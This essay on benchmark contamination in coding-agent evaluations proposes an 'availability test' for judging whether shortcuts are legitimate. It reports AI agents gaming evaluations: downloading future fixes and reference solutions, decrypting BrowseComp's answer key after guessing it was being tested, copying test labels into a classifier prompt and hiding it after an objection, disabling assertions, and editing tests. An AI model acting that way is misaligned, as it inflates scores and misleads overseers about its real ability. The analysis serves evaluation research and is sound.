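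The pass rates of NVIDIA's agents on SWE-bench Multilingual fell by 9.4 to 12.7 points without network access, close to the 9.1 points that Opus 4.8 lost on the same benchmark in Cursor's sealed environment. NVIDIA's agents still had the project's past commits, so losing those can't explain the drop.

DeepSWE gives a rough idea of how much of the drop comes from losing legitimate help. Almost no finished repairs were available for its tasks, and disconnecting the network lowered the models' scores by 1.5 to 4.4 points. If losing documentation and similar help lowers scores about as much on SWE-bench Multilingual, copied fixes account for roughly 5 to 11 points of the drop there. This is only a rough estimate, because the two benchmarks differ in difficulty and programming languages, but it suggests that most of the drop on old public bugs reflects inflated scores.

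The NVIDIA counts don't directly measure failures of the availability test, because the judges had instructions to treat reading the upstream project's issues and comments as a shortcut. Some of that discussion predates the fix, and any contributor could have read it. The agent's instructions also affect how common shortcuts are. Attempts became rare when the researchers told the models to produce original work.

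According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents in mid-June 2026, because some models had copied solutions from commit histories. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in Codex, rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and passed Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. Copying may not explain the whole change, since the switch also removed SWE-bench Pro's broken tasks.

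### Answers supplied by the harness

Writing new tasks keeps agents from downloading an old repair, but it doesn't help if the benchmark's own answers leak. *Search-Time Data Contamination*, by Han, Mankikar and colleagues, describes how an agent's web search can return a page with the test question, or something very close to it, next to the answer. A key can also be on the test machine from the start. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file where its staff had accidentally left it.

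The people who enter an agent on a leaderboard can supply the key as well, because they write the harness. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* names several entries that had this kind of help:

- Pilot, from QuantFlow, uploaded each task's folder of tests while setting up the agent. QuantFlow called this an accident. Terminal-Bench's team removed the entry and invited the company to submit again.
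- ForgeCode's agent begins by writing itself a file of notes called AGENTS.md. In several runs it downloaded the task's solution from the internet and included it in the notes. The team changed the scores of those runs to zero.
- OB-1, from OpenBlock, carried encrypted solutions inside the agent's program file. The team removed it from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.

*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein et al., 2026) examines leaks of this kind and reports that the score of one Terminal-Bench 2 entry dropped from 81.8% to about 71.7% once the leaked answers were discounted. This drop of about ten points is similar in size to those on SWE-bench Multilingual.

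Terminal-Bench's team uses "cheating" only for what submitters do and "reward hacking" for a model exploiting a loophole. The distinction matters for penalties, since a company that planted answers deserves harsher treatment than one whose model found them online. It doesn't change what the score predicts, because a user's task doesn't come with a folder of hidden tests, and the notes file won't contain a solution if nobody has published one.

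OB-1 is an odd case because its answer file was inside the program, so every customer who installed that version would have received a copy. The file still fails the test because it holds solutions to Terminal-Bench's tasks and the customer has a different task, but an evaluator who asked only whether the file would exist in deployment would have to accept it.

Stein and colleagues also report a leak through the harness on *USACO*, a benchmark of 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, a programming contest. The benchmark's materials include the tests and written analyses of the problems, so a harness that passes the wrong file to the agent can reveal the whole method. In May 2026 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by researchers at Princeton, listed a top USACO score of 69.71%, with no note about a leak and no corrected figure.

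### The encrypted key to BrowseComp

BrowseComp uses 1,266 questions to test whether an agent can find obscure information on the web. Its designers encrypted the answers so that a search would not turn them up by accident. In early 2026 Anthropic ran a team of Claude Opus 4.6 copies on it, in which one copy assigned searches to the others. In March Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reported that an improved check had flagged 11 answers that the copies reached in an unintended way.

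pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a summary of Anthropic's account, attributes most of these cases to ordinary leaks, such as papers and blog posts that contained benchmark material. In the other two, the model decrypted the answer key.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that after hundreds of failed searches, the model began to suspect that the question came from a test because it was so oddly specific. It worked through a list of known benchmarks, rejected one called GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, and eventually identified BrowseComp. The benchmark's public code contained the encryption method and the password, so the model wrote a program to decrypt the answers. Its web tool couldn't read the encrypted file, but the model found another copy on Hugging Face, a site where people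 share models and data, and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

In one case it then confirmed the answer with a normal web search, and in the other it submitted the answer directly. Confirming the answer doesn't make the way the model first got it legitimate. Checking a name is much easier than finding it, and BrowseComp was meant to measure the ability to find it.

Everything the model used was public, and Anthropic didn't regard the behaviour as a security problem because nobody had restricted the search. A deployed copy of the model could find the same file today. But suppose a user asks which engineer designed a footbridge that a small town demolished in the 1950s. Nobody has stored that question and its answer in an encrypted file, so the agent has no key to find, and looking for one would only waste the user's money. In four BrowseComp runs, the search for the benchmark completely replaced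 the search for the answer, and the model never gave a usable answer.

But if a local historian had named the engineer on a website, an agent that found the page would have done exactly what the user wanted, even though it copied the answer. For questions like these, an evaluator can ask whether the page would exist if nobody had built the benchmark. The historian's page would, but a paper that prints BrowseComp's questions and answers would not. For future commits, the evaluator still has to compare dates, because a project's maintainers would have fixed its bugs even if nobody had built SWE-bench.

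The leaks had almost no effect on the BrowseComp score. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran the 11 questions, and the model still got eight right, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong without a rerun, the score would have been about 85.9%. It did use that stricter method for the single-agent version, where marking three flagged answers wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Both scores fell by the same amount, but only the first drop measures score inflation, because the single agent might have found some of its three answers without the leak.

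## Documentation, public fixes and the choice of reference deployment

The encrypted BrowseComp answers existed only because someone had built a benchmark. Most of what agents look up is unrelated to benchmarks, and nearly all of it passes the availability test. For example, an agent that reads a library's manual is using only information that every user of the library has.

The same is true of commits from before the task's starting point. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, considered whether to include the git history when it packaged the SWE-bench environments for public use. Its engineer concluded that a model should have the past history, "like a human developer would", but nothing from after the maintainers merged the fix. The engineer also suspected that later commits might still be reachable after a rewind, for example through the version tags that mark releases.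 This seemed unlikely to be a problem with the models of the time, but it could become one with future models.

Programmers also routinely read the source code of a dependency (another project's code that the program relies on), for example when the manual doesn't make clear what a function does. But an agent that can download a dependency can download the project it is repairing in the same way. On a SWE-bench Verified task from astropy, an astronomy library, an agent wrote that it wanted to check a function in a much older version, from before recent changes. It then tried to download release 4.3. Adams and colleagues list this among the attempts to find a reference solution outside GitHub. But if that release predated the task's starting point, any contributor could have downloaded it too, and comparing broken code with an older version is a standard way to find out what went wrong. The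 command failed, so the agent gained nothing from it in this case.

A fix that was already public when the user asked for help should also pass. Whether a fix was public by then depends on who the user is.

### One commit, two users

In the leap-day example, the task was set in March 2021, and the agent copied six lines from an April 2021 commit. Copying them fails the availability test if the score is meant to predict how well the agent would work for the library's maintainers, because when they receive a report of a new crash, there is no later commit to copy.

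Suppose an insurance company still runs the March 2021 release. One of its programs crashes on a policy that began on 29 February, and an employee asks an agent to repair it. The agent searches the library's public history, finds the commit called "Fix leap-day addition" and applies the six lines to the company's copy. This serves the company better than spending an hour inventing a repair without looking. The maintainers reviewed the change and other people have used it for years, so it is probably safer than anything the agent would write itself.

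The agent may type exactly the same commands and submit the same code in both cases. The verdict differs only because the insurance company made its request after the fix and the maintainers made theirs before it.

The company's agent still has to identify which of the library's many changes fixes the crash and check that the change works with the older code around it. It might also consider upgrading the whole library, which would bring in other fixes but could break programs that rely on the old behaviour. An evaluator could build a good benchmark from such requests, but it would measure a different ability from fixing a bug that nobody has solved.

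Some projects require contributors to reuse a public fix. Linux developers maintain older releases of the kernel, called stable releases, alongside the main line of development, called mainline. The Linux kernel documentation's *Everything you ever wanted to know about Linux -stable releases* states that a patch for a stable release, or an equivalent fix, "must already exist in Linux mainline". An agent that devised an original repair for a stable kernel would break this rule, however good the repair was. The documentation also requires anyone who sends a patch directly to the stable mailing list to cite the ID of the mainline commit, so the copying is open.

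CAISI remarked that an agent fixing real software could not "peek ahead" at someone else's fix. That is true for the maintainers with a new crash, but not for the insurance company or anyone who looks after a stable kernel.

SWE-bench is a mixture of these situations. As Brand and Denain point out, the code on the machine is what a maintainer would have had before the fix, but the web is current. An agent that looks around finds an old library and a fix that came out years ago, as the insurance company's agent would. Unless the instruction gives a date, the agent has little reason to assume it is working in the past. This is a fair defence of the agent's conduct, but it doesn't make the score a good forecast of how well the agent will fix new bugs.

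### Who chooses the deployment

One objection to this test is that its verdict depends on the reference deployment, so a developer could justify almost any shortcut by choosing a suitable deployment afterwards. If a model copied most of its fixes, for example, its developer could say that the benchmark represents companies with outdated software, and this would be true of some customers.

The best protection is to name the deployment before running the benchmark and to use the same one for every model. The developer's claims should also match that deployment, so that the developer can't announce a score that represents outdated software as evidence that the model solves new problems. Hamin and Edelman recommend that evaluators standardise what agents may use on each benchmark. Jain wants teams to decide which behaviour they are measuring and to explain their setup when they report results.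 Naming a user and a date would be more specific than either recommendation, and it would settle the case of the six copied lines.

Readers can sometimes infer the reference deployment from how a benchmark is scored. FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, consists of changes to real open-source projects. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes its version of the benchmark as grading each change on whether a maintainer would merge it. A maintainer has no use for a change that is already in the project, so the imagined request must come before the fix. Consistent with this, agents have internet access, but an attempt scores zero if they looked up the original pull request or its merge commit. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes an earlier version of the benchmark that similarly separated legitimate internet use from sources that contain the solution.

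If an agent fetches code from a mirror (a copy of the repository on another site), a passing attempt goes to a language model that reviews the evidence, instead of automatically losing its points. This makes sense, because a mirror can hold old code as well as the fix.

### Colleagues' unfinished work

Maintainers working at the commit to which a benchmark rewinds a project had no future commits to look at, but they could usually see each other's current work in unmerged branches. A programmer starting on a bug often lists all the branches, or searches the open pull requests, to avoid repeating a colleague's half-finished work. An agent that does the same on a benchmark may find commits made after the one it was given.

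The software company Superconductor found agents doing this on its own benchmark. One agent used GitHub's command-line tool to view an issue, search other issues and list pull requests, and the record shows that it was looking for the pull request with the known answer. A developer at most software companies could run the same three commands as part of normal work.

Superconductor responded by cleaning up each repository before an agent starts, keeping the agent's branch and the history behind its starting commit, and deleting all other branches and any remaining traces of later commits. The company considers the result representative of real engineering because agents can still examine changes and read the earlier history. That is mostly right, but the clean-up also deletes any branches that colleagues were already working on at the time of the starting commit. Poolside's repair of SWE-Bench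 Pro has the same side effect because it removes all history outside the current branch. A more faithful environment would keep the other branches as they stood at that time. However, someone would have to reconstruct them, and a branch that already contained most of the eventual fix would make the task too easy to be informative.

Even when a colleague's branch is legitimately available, copying it may not be the best response. If it contains a finished fix that is waiting for review, the user might prefer to be told about it rather than receive a second copy. A grader that only runs tests on submitted code cannot reward an agent for reporting the existing fix.

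### A related renderer and a speedrun

Terminal-Bench raises a different problem because most of its tasks don't come from old bugs with dated fixes. The evaluator has to judge how closely users' tasks resemble the benchmark's, since checking whether a page appeared before or after some date isn't enough.

In the path-tracing task that Adams and colleagues describe, for example, an agent found smallpt, a published renderer. How much this should count depends on the imagined user. A student who wants a simple path tracer is well served by an agent that knows where to find one. But the task is called path-tracing-reverse, which suggests reverse engineering, or working out how an existing program works. A company that has lost the source code of its own renderer might ask for this, and it would be unlikely to find a similar renderer online. Under the availability test, using smallpt is therefore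 acceptable if the user is the student, but the agent's pass should count for little if the user is the company.

Another Terminal-Bench task, extract-moves-from-video, requires the agent to download a YouTube video. It shows a speedrun (an attempt to finish a game as fast as possible) of Zork I, an old adventure game played by typing commands. Judging by its name, the task is to recover those commands from the pictures. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, running in Codex, searched the web for the video's title together with the word "commands" and searched speedrun.com, a site where players record their runs, for the route. Adams and colleagues present this as a search for the reference solution.

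The speedrun route would exist even if nobody had built Terminal-Bench, so it passes the check that the BrowseComp key failed. It still isn't clear that the shortcut should pass the availability test. Someone who wants the moves from a famous speedrun should be glad to get them from a published list, provided the agent checks that the list matches the video. But most people who want text from a video, such as a recording of a colleague demonstrating a program, have no such list. If the task represents reading videos in general, the shortcut therefore fails the test.

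It is also uncertain whether the search helped. Harbor Hub, a site that publishes records of agent runs, lists six attempts at the task by GPT-5.4 in Codex, four of which passed. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which attempt made the search or whether it found a usable route. Terminal-Bench gives no points for solutions that an agent finds on the internet, so a pass that relied on the route would presumably lose its score no matter which user one has in mind.

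### Why Poolside kept the web open

Poolside could have prevented these searches by disconnecting its agents from the internet, and it did try to block GitHub. The block worked on the SWE-bench family, whose answers are on GitHub. But the software that sets up the agents and runs the graders needed GitHub to install packages, and Adams and colleagues did not want to discourage agents from reading the source code of dependencies on GitHub. Some agents then turned to web archives, package registries and Bitbucket, another code-hosting site, although not all of these attempts succeeded.

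Blocking the whole web was impossible for many benchmarks. For example, an agent can't extract moves from a YouTube video it can't download. Even if every task could run offline, Adams and colleagues would not want to block the web, because web search is part of what they want to measure.

For the availability test, disconnecting the network changes the reference deployment. The score then predicts how well the agent would work for a bank or a defence contractor whose machines have no internet connection. It is less useful to a startup whose agents search the web all day, and the startup may choose the wrong model if one agent is much better than another at using documentation.

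### When reading the artifact is the task

Artificial Analysis deals with this by leaving the network on and judging what the agent retrieved. For tasks that require the agent to reproduce or measure a public artifact, such as a dataset or program, it tells its judge model that "reading that artifact may be the intended work rather than a shortcut" and that the judge should decide from what the instruction asks for. If a task asks how many rows a public dataset has, for example, downloading the dataset and counting them is the honest solution. Finding the number in the benchmark's answer file would be cheating, even though both files are public and give the same answer.

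*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* applies this guidance to 2,300 passing attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The judge, a DeepSeek model, labelled 17 of them as reward hacking. Most exploited the test machine or the grader, and only four involved an answer from outside.

Three of the four were on a task in which the compiler for OCaml, a programming language, crashes while building itself, and the user writes that they seem to have broken something. The agents downloaded the upstream source and copied a one-line fix from it. The judge counted this as hacking, and the passes certainly don't measure debugging ability. But a programmer who has just broken a private copy of a public project would naturally compare it with the public version. That comparison would reveal the fix if the user had damaged a line that used to work, but normally not if the crash came from new code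 the user had written. Whether the copying was a hack therefore depends on how the user caused the crash. An evaluator who intended the harder problem could have said in the instruction that no upstream version contains the fix.

The other case, a task called mteb-retrieve, is easier to judge. The agents in this study proposed several actions at each step, and a second model selected one. Because the task was ambiguous, the selecting model reasoned that the benchmark's source code probably defined the expected answer. It chose an attempt to reach the benchmark's repository, and later chose actions that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution. No user's request comes with a repository that defines the right answer, but an agent can ask the user what an ambiguous request means. An agent working alone on a benchmark usually can't ask, so an unclear task may lead it to search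 in a way that would be unnecessary in real use.

### The agent's deployment and its product's

In the cases so far, the user wanted the agent's own output. When an agent builds a product that will itself be used, the availability test can give opposite results for the agent's deployment and the product's.

A developer was improving a spam classifier, a language model that labels messages as spam or not. Its prompt contained a few labeled examples. The classifier got some test messages wrong, so the developer asked a coding assistant to add more examples, different from the existing ones. The assistant copied failing test messages into the prompt with their labels. The classifier then passed many of the tests it had failed before, because its prompt now contained the answers. When the developer objected, the assistant copied test messages again in a way that was harder to notice.

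The developer later gave a similar request to four models, 20 times each, with a set of 20 test messages and a classifier that scored about 75%. Qwen3-coder copied test messages in 15 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 11. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never copied one word for word, although some of Sonnet's examples closely followed the pattern of a test message. The experiment is small and doesn't cover the newest models, but it shows that the original incident was not a one-off.

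The test messages were available to the assistant in real use, because the developer had supplied the file. An evaluator who takes the assistant's work as the reference deployment would have to accept the copying. But the classifier's job is to label new messages, which arrive without labels. Suppose the classifier got 15 of the 20 test messages right, and the assistant copied the other five. The test score could rise to 100% while the classifier remained about as bad as before on new mail.

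The evaluator should use the deployment in which the score has to hold. The developer ran the test to learn how the classifier would perform on real messages, so the evaluator should check whether the labels would be available to the classifier there. The same applies to a benchmark that ranks coding agents by the accuracy of the classifiers they build, so its grader needs messages the agent has never seen.

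This doesn't forbid the assistant from opening the test file. It might notice that the classifier keeps missing fake delivery notices, and write several new examples of these. The classifier would probably get better at recognising such notices in real mail too. The test score would still be a little too high, because the assistant chose the examples with the test messages in mind. Fresh messages would be needed to measure how much too high.

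### A graded version

A pass-or-fail verdict is too crude if some users have a ready solution and others don't. The insurance company's programmers probably face both situations in the same week. A simple weighted average can replace the verdict. The formula below is an illustration rather than an established method, and its first set of figures is invented.

score = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀

Here p is the share of tasks for which a ready solution exists and the agent could reach it. The agent's pass rate is s₁ on those tasks and s₀ on the rest. Suppose s₁ is 0.95 and s₀ is 0.70. If 60% of the benchmark's tasks have a ready solution, the agent scores 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.85. If only 10% of the tasks in real use have one, it should pass 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.725 of them. The benchmark therefore overstates the agent's pass rate in real use by 12.5 points, even though the agent works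 the same way in both places. This error equals the difference in p between the benchmark and real use, multiplied by the difference between s₁ and s₀, so it is zero if p is the same in both places or if the agent gains nothing from ready solutions.

Cursor's results allow a rough calculation with real scores. Every task in SWE-bench Multilingual has a public fix, so the standard score is close to s₁, and the score in the sealed environment is close to s₀. Using the figures from Jain for Cursor's Composer 2.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, the formula gives these expected pass rates:

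| Share of bugs with a public fix (p) | Composer 2.5 (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.6 | 76.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.4 | 76.1 |
| 0.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| 0.9 | 78.4 | 76.3 |
| 1 | 79.2 | 76.3 |

The two models perform equally well when p is about 0.61. A team that mostly backports known fixes would do better with Composer 2.5, while one that mostly deals with new bugs would do better with Opus 4.6. The calculation assumes that users' bugs are otherwise like the benchmark's and that sealing the environment removed only the fixes. Sealing also removed some legitimate help, so the real s₀ is probably somewhat higher for both models.

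To use the formula, a buyer needs a value of p for their own work, and an audit of a benchmark can't supply it. Jain found that Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its passes on SWE-bench Pro, but every task there had an available answer, so the figure measures only how often the model used one. Estimating p would require a dated sample of real requests to agents. For each request, researchers would have to search for a solution that was public on that date, or that was in a private repository the agent could read, and then apply it to confirm that it worked. Searches can miss solutions, so the result would be a minimum. The researchers would also have to decide how much adaptation a solution can need and still count as ready.

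The choice of sample could easily distort the estimate of p. If people search for a known fix themselves and turn to an agent only when they find none, p will be lower for the agent's tasks than for bugs in general. If they give the agent routine upgrades and keep the interesting bugs, it will be higher. For maintainers of stable Linux kernels, the rules make p close to 1.

A company can roughly estimate p from its own records by counting how many past bugs its programmers closed by upgrading a library or copying a published fix. If they closed 30 of the last 200 that way, p is at least 0.15, and it could be higher because they may have overlooked other fixes. At 0.15, Opus 4.6 would be a little over three points ahead of Composer 2.5, although it was almost three points behind in Cursor's own runs with the standard harness.

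## Solutions the model remembers from training

An agent can also reproduce a fix without looking it up, because the model may have seen it in training. Developers train language models on huge amounts of public text and code, including the popular projects that benchmarks take their bugs from. In the leap-day example, an agent with no network connection and a clean git history could still write the same six lines as the April 2021 commit because the model had learned them.

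Remembered solutions are a problem for the availability test because a model's memory is part of the model, so it is available to every customer. Taken literally, the test would allow a model to use anything it remembers, even a benchmark's whole answer key.

An evaluator can judge a remembered solution the same way as a fix found on a public website, by asking whether a user with a new problem would have an equivalent. If the user's bug is still open, the model can't remember the repair, because nobody has written it yet. A pass that depends on a remembered patch is therefore poor evidence of how the model would do on new work.

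Memory helps users like the insurance company that still runs the March 2021 release. But it covers fewer bugs than a web search, because the model can only remember fixes that were public when its developer collected the training data. As the model ages, it will remember fixes for a smaller share of its users' bugs.

### Techniques, results and patches

Whether a remembered solution passes the test depends on how specific the memory is. A model might remember that date libraries often move an impossible date back to the last day of the month. Using this technique passes because it is general and helps with many bugs, whether or not anyone has fixed them. Much of a programmer's experience is knowledge like this.

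A published result, such as a formula or the best known design for a standard component, completely answers one question. But people publish such results for others to use, and many users will ask that question. A model that recalls one should pass if the score is meant to measure how well it handles ordinary engineering requests, but should get little credit if the score is meant to measure work on unsolved problems.

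The exact patch for an old bug helps only someone who still has that bug, so recalling the patch fails the test unless the reference deployment runs outdated software.

Knowledge of a particular project is harder to classify. A model that knows where Django keeps its database code will find bugs there faster, including new ones, which helps Django users. That knowledge doesn't help a company whose code has never been public, so the evaluator has to decide which of these users the score should represent.

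### Contamination before and during the evaluation

CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, which happens while the agent works on the task, from training-data contamination, in which the model's training data included benchmark data. Either can occur without the other. If a model came out in March 2026 and maintainers fixed a bug in June, the model can't remember the fix, but an agent with web access can download it. An agent without network access can't download the fix for a bug from 2019 but may remember it.

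Sealing the test machine keeps an agent from looking up solutions, but preventing recall takes newly written tasks. During a run of *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the agent's machine can reach only the server that hosts the model. Anthropic's Opus 5 still solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks. It couldn't have downloaded the fixes during the run, but it may have remembered some from training, since the tasks come from public projects.

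In an earlier test on the same benchmark, a frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the evaluators blocked GitHub, it still solved 237 of them. The model could evidently do about two thirds of these tasks without the download, but the result doesn't show whether it worked out the repairs or remembered them.

### How often agents act on recalled code

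The NVIDIA study *Shortcutting the Fix* tried to count recall directly. Its judges counted recall only when an agent acted on its memory of the upstream project, for instance by writing code it remembered, and not when it reasoned about what the project's code might look like.

The table shows results on SWE-bench Multilingual as percentages of all attempts. "Told not to" means the model was instructed not to use outside solutions or recalled code.

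| Model | Recall helped, network on | Recall helped, network off | Recall helped, network off and told not to | Pass rate, network off | Pass rate, network off and told not to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 16.0 | 25.2 | 6.1 | 71.2 | 73.1 |
| GLM | 13.1 | 23.4 | 4.3 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen | 20.7 | 33.9 | 8.7 | 76.9 | 79.0 |

All three models relied on memory more often when they couldn't download anything.

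These figures are shaky, however. Two of the researchers checked 100 of Qwen's offline attempts by hand, and agreed with the model judges on whether a shortcut had succeeded in only 70 of them, compared with 93 when the network was on. In the offline attempts, the judges found 30 successes and the humans found 24, but only 12 were the same. Assigning those numbers of successes at random would have produced agreement on about 60 attempts, so 70 is not much better than chance. The totals are fairly close, so the overall rate may be roughly right even though individual verdicts are unreliable. The sample also favoured tasks whose results differed between conditions, which may have made it harder than average.

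The tasks in DeepSWE are newly written, so models should have little to remember. With the network off, the judges found no successful recall by GLM or Qwen on this benchmark, but they found it in 24.0% of DeepSeek's attempts. The judges may have mistaken invented code for remembered code, and they disagreed with one another about success in a quarter of these attempts. DeepSeek may also have recalled related code from the same projects. That recall would pass the availability test, because it helped with tasks that had no published fix.

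### Why recall looks like skill

A remembered fix is harder to detect than a downloaded one because the trajectory contains no download command. The only evidence, if there is any, is a remark in the agent's reasoning, and the NVIDIA judges had to rely on such remarks. In one example from their instructions, an agent working on the networking project linkerd2 writes that it has "decent memory of linkerd2 source since it's my training data".

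A remark like this can be wrong, because the model may mistakenly report remembering code that it is making up. It may also reproduce a patch from training without saying so. If two agents submit the same patch and only one writes that it remembers the upstream version, the judges will record a shortcut for that agent alone.

The patch often doesn't show whether the agent remembered the solution, since two programmers may independently write the same short repair, as in the pytest case. A long patch that reproduces the maintainers' odd variable names and comments is better evidence of recall, but an agent can also remember the idea behind a repair and write the code differently.

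*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models remembered solutions before they saw any code. Each model was given the ID of a SWE-bench Verified task and a few facts from the bug report, then more facts in rounds. After each round, human experts checked whether the model's answer contained details of the real fix that it hadn't been given. Every model showed signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks and produced actual lines of the patch or details of the tests on more than 18%.

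The lower figure measures remembered fixes better, because the higher one includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows the project could often guess from the bug report.

### Disguising the repository

Chen and colleagues then disguised the repositories to find out how much the models depended on familiarity with the code. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions, and rewrote the code around each bug without fixing it. Django's QuerySet, for example, might become LedgerSuite. The programs behaved as before, and software translated the names in the agent's commands back to the originals.

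Pass rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini dropped from 46.8% to 35.6%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memory, dropped the most. For each of the other three models, renaming lowered the pass rate more than any other single change.

The disguise might simply have made the tasks harder. To check this, the researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks newer than the model, and it solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. A drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, so chance could have hidden it. The result supports the memory explanation, but a larger test with more models would be much more convincing.

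The drop also reflects the loss of knowledge other than remembered fixes. On one Django task, the agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the disguised ones, but submitted the same patch both times. It had mainly lost its knowledge of where things are in Django, and that knowledge would still help a user with a new Django bug. So the drop may overstate how much the models gained from remembered fixes. It could also understate that gain, because a model that recognises the bug under its new names can still recall how the maintainers repaired it.

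### Telling a model not to remember

Evaluators can disconnect an agent from the network, but not from what the model remembers. On old public bugs, the simplest thing they can do is ask the agent not to use that memory. The instruction in *Shortcutting the Fix* forbids the agent to "recall or reproduce upstream source code or pull requests", even to check its own work, and warns that the evaluators will discard any solution that draws on outside help.

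With the network off, the instruction cut successful recall by about three quarters or more, but pass rates hardly changed. Before the instruction, between 15.2% and 26.3% of offline attempts had passed with the help of a shortcut, nearly always recall. If those passes had needed the recalled code, pass rates should have fallen sharply. The models may have been able to write the repairs themselves, or they may have kept using what they remembered but stopped mentioning it, which the judges would have had trouble detecting.

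That second possibility is the main argument against such an instruction. A model can't set aside what it learned in training the way an agent can decide not to open a web page, and it may not know where an idea came from. Discarding solutions that an agent admits to remembering also penalises it for being open, while an agent that uses the same memory without saying so still passes.

A maintainer would also never give this instruction, since anyone with a broken program wants the best repair available. Still, the DeepSWE results suggest that the instruction doesn't make agents avoid ordinary knowledge. Offline pass rates rose by 0.9 to 4.7 points with it, possibly because agents wasted less time looking for fixes that didn't exist.

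The instruction seems worth including when a benchmark uses old bugs, because it is easy to add and makes the evaluator's intent clear. But even if the model rarely admits to recall afterwards, its score may still depend on it. Tasks newer than the model's training data are better evidence, provided the evaluator also prevents agents from downloading the fixes.

### The 60-comparator sorting network

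The remembered solutions discussed so far have been patches that few users need, but the discover_sorting task in AutoLab, mentioned earlier as a probable false pass, involves a published result that an engineer might well want. The agent has to build a network that sorts 16 inputs with as few comparators as possible. A comparator compares two values and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The agent starts from a network with 80 comparators, and the reference solution has 60.

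Checking a 16-input sorting network is much easier than finding a small one. A network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any other values too, so a program needs to test only 2¹⁶ (65,536) sequences. An agent that remembers the published network can skip the search, which is nearly all the work.

Shao and colleagues called the audited agent's full score misleading. They thought the task was meant to test the ability to search for a network, but the agent had submitted the published one, apparently from memory.

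This pass is valid under the availability test if the user is an engineer who just needs the network. An agent that searched for hours and returned a network with 62 comparators would serve the engineer worse, and the model will produce the same design from memory for the next engineer who asks.

Shao and colleagues could accept all of this and still object, because their complaint is about what the task was meant to measure. The benchmark's own description supports both sides. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *AutoLab* that beating the starting network requires "either reproducing the literature's hand-tuned optimal layouts" or a careful computer search, so they evidently expected some agents to use known designs. But they built the benchmark as a whole to test long periods of improvement by experiment, and an agent that recalls the network doesn't need to run any experiments. Someone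 who uses the AutoLab average to predict how agents will perform on problems without published answers should give the pass little weight, because that reference deployment has no equivalent of the remembered network.

Shao and colleagues recommend using a new or unpublished problem and withholding the best known answer. Changing the number of inputs wouldn't be enough, because people have published good networks for many sizes. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a task in which an agent must beat a published record instead. The agent chose 31 inputs and started from the record network of 180 comparators, so remembering that network gave it no advantage. The final network it checked also had 180 comparators, so it did not beat the record.

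Almost every agent might score zero on a benchmark made up of such tasks. A designer could instead change the rules so that the published networks no longer qualify, for example by forbidding comparisons between certain pairs of positions in the list. The agent could still use everything it knows about sorting networks, but it would have to find one that fits the new rules itself.

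## Illegitimate shortcuts that would also work in deployment

The remembered sorting network is a mild false pass, because the engineer who asks for a network still gets a good one. In other false passes, the program stays broken, or the agent breaks into a computer system and the user has to explain it. The agent uses only things that a real project or computer network would also contain, so the shortcut passes the availability test, but hardly any user who knew about it would accept it.

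### Tests that real projects also have

CAISI searched its SWE-bench Verified logs for code that passed the tests but would clearly fail as a repair in the real project. It found such code in five of the 498 tasks that OpenAI's o4-mini attempted, and in none of the attempts by GPT-5, o3, Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528. Hamin and Edelman give the rate as 0.2%, which appears to be an average over all five models; the rate for o4-mini alone is 1%.

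One of these tasks involved an assertion, a line that stops a program if a condition is false. The assertion failed because some keys and values overlapped, and the bug report suggested removing the duplicates. o4-mini instead commented out the assertion so it no longer ran, and submitted that as the fix. On other tasks, it added special logic for the cases in the tests.

The availability test does not rule this out, because the agent may edit the source file, and a contributor to the project has the same file and can disable the same line. But the duplicates remain after the change, and the program no longer warns anyone about them.

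In the leap-day example, an agent could write a rule that returns 28 February 2021 whenever someone adds a year to 29 February 2020. If the hidden tests use only the date from the bug report, the rule passes them, but the program crashes again on 29 February 2024. If the agent handled other bugs the same way, the benchmark score would correctly predict how often its code passes tests in real use but overstate how often it fixes the bugs.

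Some of these shortcuts would work better in deployment than on a benchmark. All five models sometimes edited SWE-bench Verified's test files, for example to change an expected output or skip a failing test. This never helped them, because the scoring system restores the original files before grading. In a company where nobody reviews changes to the tests, the edits would stay, and the project would appear to work.

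### Tests that no honest solution can pass

A passing result often leaves it unclear whether an agent repaired the code or merely satisfied the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written task. In the one-off version, a single expected value is wrong. For instance, a function that counts certain integers between 10 and 20 should return 2, but the altered test requires 3. In the conflicting version, the correct test remains and a second test contradicts it.

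The instructions told agents to follow the written specification, to stop if they found a flawed test, and not to modify the tests. Any pass is therefore a violation, so the ideal score is zero. The agents could still read and change the test files, because programmers commonly can, and they had up to ten submissions with feedback on failed tests.

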